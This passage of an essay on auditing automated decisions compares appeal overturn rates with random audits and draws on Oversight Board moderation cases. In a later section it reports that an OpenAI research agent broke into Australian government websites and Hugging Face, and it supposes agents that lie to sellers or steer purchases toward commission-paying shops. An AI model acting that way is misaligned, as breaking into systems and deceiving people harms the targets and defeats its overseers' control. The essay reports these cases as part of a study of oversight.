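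Reversals show only a minimum error rate, and the real rate can be much higher. In the first column of the table above, reviewers reverse 1,000 of a million decisions, which shows an error rate of at least 0.1% when the real rate is 5%. Platforms covered by the EU's Digital Services Act reversed almost 50 million of roughly 15 billion decisions, so at least about 0.3% were wrong if the reversals were genuine. The real rate could be 0.5% or 10%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore say that a low count does not validate a platform's moderation.

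Their check also needs a target to compare with, but the Act does not make platforms declare one in advance, and it does not define the "accuracy" they must report. If a platform measured accuracy by the results of complaints, comparing it with those results would be circular. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show how often real records would contradict a real target.

### Random audits and clusters of complaints

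An auditor who checks 2,000 randomly chosen decisions will find about 100 mistakes if the error rate is 5%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0096

The margin is about one percentage point either way. It is practically the same whether a system makes 100,000 decisions or 100 million, and it does not depend on anyone complaining.

This audit of 2,000 decisions would probably miss a fault that affects one decision in 10,000, since there is about an 82% chance (0.9999^2000) that none of them has it. If one did appear, it would be one odd case among a hundred ordinary mistakes. The auditor would need about 30,000 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and about 92,000 for the same chance of seeing it at least five times, which might be enough to suggest a pattern.

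In a system that makes 100 million decisions, the same fault affects 10,000 people. If 2% of them complain, the organisation receives 200 complaints with the same cause. At the contest rates in the first column of the table, those 200 are among about 290,000 complaints, so nobody will spot them by reading complaints as they arrive.

To find an error that affects many people, someone has to count complaints by what they have in common. Suppose a lender's software misreads every payslip from one payroll company. Normally, 10,000 applicants would produce about 29 complaints, so 200 would stand out to anyone who sorted complaints by payroll company. The applicants may also be able to explain the error, because they have the payslips and an auditor may see only the lender's file.

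The two methods are more useful together. With perfect review, every wrong decision that someone contests becomes a reversal, so an audit's error rate can show what share of wronged people get a correction:

w = reversals ÷ (decisions × error rate)

With 1,000 reversals, a million decisions and an audited error rate of 5%, w, the share of wrong decisions that are reversed, is 2%, or between about 1.7% and 2.5% given the audit's margin of error. An overseer could calculate this for each language or region, using a separate audit sample for each. If a platform has the same error rate for Polish and German posts but reverses a quarter as many Polish removals per million decisions, Polish users with good cases are winning reversals a quarter as often as German users, which the overturn rate alone could not establish.

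Complaints can also expose a bad audit. Auditors often share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they check, so they can make the same errors. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if appeals lead a platform to admit more mistakes than its audit indicates, the audit or the records are probably at fault. They also describe work by Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus on the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. The board randomly chose 5 to 10% of its draft opinions for quality review, and the researchers compared these cases with the results of veterans' further appeals. The quality review had no appreciable effect on how often cases came back to the board, which the board could not have learned from the quality reviewers' own findings.

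### From a complaint to a changed system

Before a complaint can improve an organisation's software, reviewers must record who won, the software version, the rule it applied and the fact that changed the result. An analyst then groups similar cases and looks for the cause, which might be a wrong database entry, a badly set threshold or a rule that makes no sense. Someone with authority has to fix the fault, and the organisation should then find everyone else it affected and correct the decisions about them too.

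The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows how an error can persist even when users win their appeals. A Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a person on the ground. A human reviewer at Meta had mistakenly added the image to a bank of forbidden pictures, and software then removed matching copies across the platform. Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 won.

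Grouping these appeals was easy because the software had already matched the pictures. Meta's monitoring alerted its engineers to the successful appeals. A month later, when the board took up one user's case, the cartoon was still in the bank. Meta then removed it from the bank, restored the other copies and cancelled the penalties, including those of people who had never appealed.

The user who reached the board had lost an appeal to Meta, and so was apparently one of the five whose appeals failed. The 210 users who won got their posts back and had no reason to go further. Australians who won tribunal cases over Robodebt were in a similar position, and their wins changed nothing for anyone else. Meta did not let the board publish the total number of removals, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people the fault affected for each person who appealed.

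Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, that some teams already pulled items with many appeals for review within 48 hours. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". After a small number of successful appeals over an image, the circuit breaker stops the software from acting on that image until someone has checked it. If the success rate of appeals in the Colombian case was steady, at least nine of the first ten would almost certainly have succeeded, so a circuit breaker could have stopped the removals long before the 215th appeal. The board also wanted Meta to publish error rates for mistakenly banked content, but Meta refused, saying the rates would give an incomplete picture.

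An earlier case did change a detection system. In January 2021 the board overturned the removal of an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, which Meta's software had treated as forbidden nudity. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that the company improved how its software recognises breast cancer from the text in a post, and deployed the change that July. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. The figure does not show how many of these posts the reviewers left up.

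Mistakes of this kind continued. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 more posts that Meta wrongly removed in late 2024 and restored only after the board asked about them. Fifteen cases cannot show whether the error rate had risen or fallen, but continuous audits of a representative sample of automated removals would have. The board recommended such audits in its first decision and says Meta never addressed the recommendation.

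These fixes came from a board that publishes its reasons and chooses cases partly for what they reveal. The EU's dispute bodies handle far more cases, but Eder and colleagues, who want platforms to learn from the rulings, give no example of a platform that has done so. Appeals Centre Europe, whose overturn rates differ considerably by policy area, has sent its observations to the European Commission for a report on systemic risks. This is another way to bring patterns to the attention of someone with power over the platform. People affected could also look for patterns themselves, and Diakopoulos mentions designs that help them find others in the same position.

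### Training on appeals

Engineers could learn from appeals most directly by retraining the model on the decisions that reviewers reversed. But in the first column of the table, reviewers correct 1,000 wrong decisions, and another 49,000 wrong decisions go uncontested. If they treated every uncontested decision as correct, the engineers would have 49 uncorrected mistakes in the new training data for every corrected one.

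Using only contested decisions avoids that problem but makes the model learn mostly from people who complain. Suppose two groups have the same size and error rate, but the first contests 2% of wrong decisions and the second contests 0.5%. The first group supplies four times as many corrections, so a model retrained on them may improve mainly for that group. The organisation would then see fewer appeals and reversals, and could easily miss that the second group was no better off.

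Appeals can bias a model toward leniency. Loan applicants contest refusals but hardly ever contest approvals, so a lender that retrained its model on appeals would learn where it was too strict but not where it was too lenient. Content moderation has less of this problem because users can also report posts that a platform left up.

Engineers can give more weight to corrections from groups that seldom appeal. If 2% of the wronged people in one group appeal successfully, each correction represents about 50 mistakes. If 0.5% do, each represents about 200. The organisation needs an audit to know these rates. The weights work only if the people who appealed resemble those in the same group who did not. They may not, since confident writers with simple cases probably appeal more. A more cautious approach is to use appeals to identify possible faults in the model, then test any change on a random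 sample of decisions. Testing it on new appeals would again leave out the people who don't appeal.

### Harms that nobody contests

If people contest none of the wrong decisions, *w* is zero and so is the overturn rate, however large *e* is. This can happen for ordinary reasons. A woman cannot complain about a job advertisement that software never showed her. If an electricity company's billing system overcharges two million customers by €3 each, it takes €6 million, but hardly anyone will spend an hour recovering €3. A random audit could find either fault if the auditor knew what to check.

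People whom a system wrongly favours have even less reason to speak up. A claimant whose insurer overpays will probably keep the money. Other customers pay for the mistake through their premiums without knowing, because nobody outside the insurer sees its approved claims. On social media, other people can often see the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues use confirmed reports about posts left online as a minimum count of the violations a platform missed, just as successful appeals give a minimum count of wrongful removals.

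Audits, like complaints, miss conduct that an organisation does not record as a decision. An AI agent working on a research task may take thousands of steps, none of which appears on any list of decisions about people. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during such a task, and the government did not learn of it for almost three months.

The agent, an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was tasked with researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency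 it had found no evidence that patients' records or personal information had been accessed.

OpenAI's security team took 54 days to document the breach, and the company took another 29 to email a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and the handling of the incident. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account.

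A better complaints procedure would not have revealed the breach, because Services Australia did not know it had anything to complain about. OpenAI found the breach by searching records of billions of training and evaluation runs. It began the search after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement. The search also uncovered breaches at a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

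One organisation noticed an attack, and the search that followed found others that had been attacked without noticing. For an AI agent, this is the equivalent of reopening uncontested cases after a successful appeal. It worked because OpenAI had kept the records and decided to search them. OpenAI also decided what was serious enough to disclose, and judged that the agent's activity at the health institute fell below its threshold. Regulators could set that threshold, set a deadline for telling those affected, and require companies to search for similar incidents after the first.

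OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the Australian activity. Victims cannot complain about conduct they cannot see, so monitoring of this kind has to detect it instead, and outsiders need some way to check that monitoring.

### Disputes over what AI agents buy

Purchases by AI agents are easier to dispute than a hidden intrusion because the customer gets a bill. Suppose a man asks an agent for a refundable flight under €300, and it books a non-refundable one for €280. The airline sold what the agent ordered, and the agent's operator may say the instructions were unclear. A dispute procedure designed for undelivered parcels would not settle who should pay.

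To decide the case, a reviewer would need the customer's instructions, the offer on the airline's website and the terms the agent accepted. The operator and the airline hold most of these records, so binding default decisions against a company that withholds them would be useful here too. The agent could also show the customer a short summary before paying for anything expensive. That would prevent some disputes and make others easier to decide, but it would remove some of the convenience that people use agents for.

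These disputes would give an overseer good evidence about large, obvious mistakes, but little about an agent that always pays €2 too much or favours shops that pay its operator a commission. The person harmed may also be on the other side of the deal. If a buyer's agent lies to a seller to get a discount, the buyer has no reason to object, so the seller needs a right to complain about the buyer's agent. When both sides use agents, perhaps no person has read the exchange, and then only a search of the records would reveal the lie.

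Agents could also make complaints more representative by checking every bill or refusal and contesting the doubtful ones, so a customer would no longer have to spend an hour disputing a €3 overcharge. If agents contested everything, *w* and *r* would both be 100%, and the overturn rate would equal the error rate. But reviewing 100 million decisions at 20 minutes each would take more than 20,000 full-time reviewers. One reviewer could check a random sample of 2,000 in about five months and estimate the error rate to within a percentage point.
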